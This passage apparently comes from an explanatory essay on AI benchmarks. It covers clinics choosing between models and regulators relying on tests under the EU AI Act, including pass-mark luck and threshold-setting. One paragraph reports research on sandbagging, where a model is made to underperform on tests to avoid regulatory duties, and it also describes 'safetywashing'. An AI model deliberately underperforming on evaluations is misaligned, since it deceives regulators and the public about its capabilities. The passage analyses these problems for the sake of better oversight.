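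The clinic can use all four approaches at different stages. It can make a shortlist from an index and shared medical tests, choose from that shortlist by testing on its own messages, and have a panel of patients and nurses set the weights. If A ranks first on a shared test but B ranks first on the clinic's own test, and the clinic's sample is large enough, it should trust its own result because its own messages are most like its future work.

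### When regulators rely on benchmarks

A clinic that relied on the wrong test can switch models, but a regulator's choice of test affects every company in the market. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, list the roles that benchmarks have in the EU AI Act besides helping to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. They expect benchmarks to play a significant part in showing that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Two expert bodies created by the Act will also contribute to developing new benchmarks. (Branford and Kraft go further and state that the Act "requires" benchmarking for high-risk systems.)

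Regulators need more from benchmarks than buyers do, because they have to decide whether a model is safe enough or powerful enough to need extra rules, not just which of two models is better. A policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that benchmarks for policy have to show "absolute capabilities", but benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at showing what a single model can do.

Companies usually want high scores to advertise, but if regulation attaches extra duties to a high score, they have a reason to aim low. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make a model underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. They also cite evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Critics call this "safetywashing".

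Luck can matter a lot near a pass mark. Suppose a system needs 62 points to go on sale, its true level is 60, and its results typically vary by two points from run to run. The system would pass a single test about 16% of the time. If the developer ran the test five times and submitted the best result, the system would pass about 58% of the time. A rule that relies on a benchmark should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and require developers to report them all.

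Benchmarks still have advantages for regulators. With a published test, companies know in advance what the law requires, all of them face the same standard, and courts have something definite to examine. A regulator who relied on experts' impressions would be harder to challenge. Regulators could require the public test along with secret test items that officials replace regularly, trials in the setting where people will use the system, and reports of harm after release.

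Even with perfect tests, someone would have to choose the pass mark. Testers can estimate how many dangerous systems each mark would let through and how many useful ones it would keep off the market. Two officials who disagree about whether a system fails in 2% or 5% of cases need to test it on more cases. More testing won't help if they agree on 3% but only one of them would ban the system, because they disagree about how much risk the public should accept in return for the benefits.
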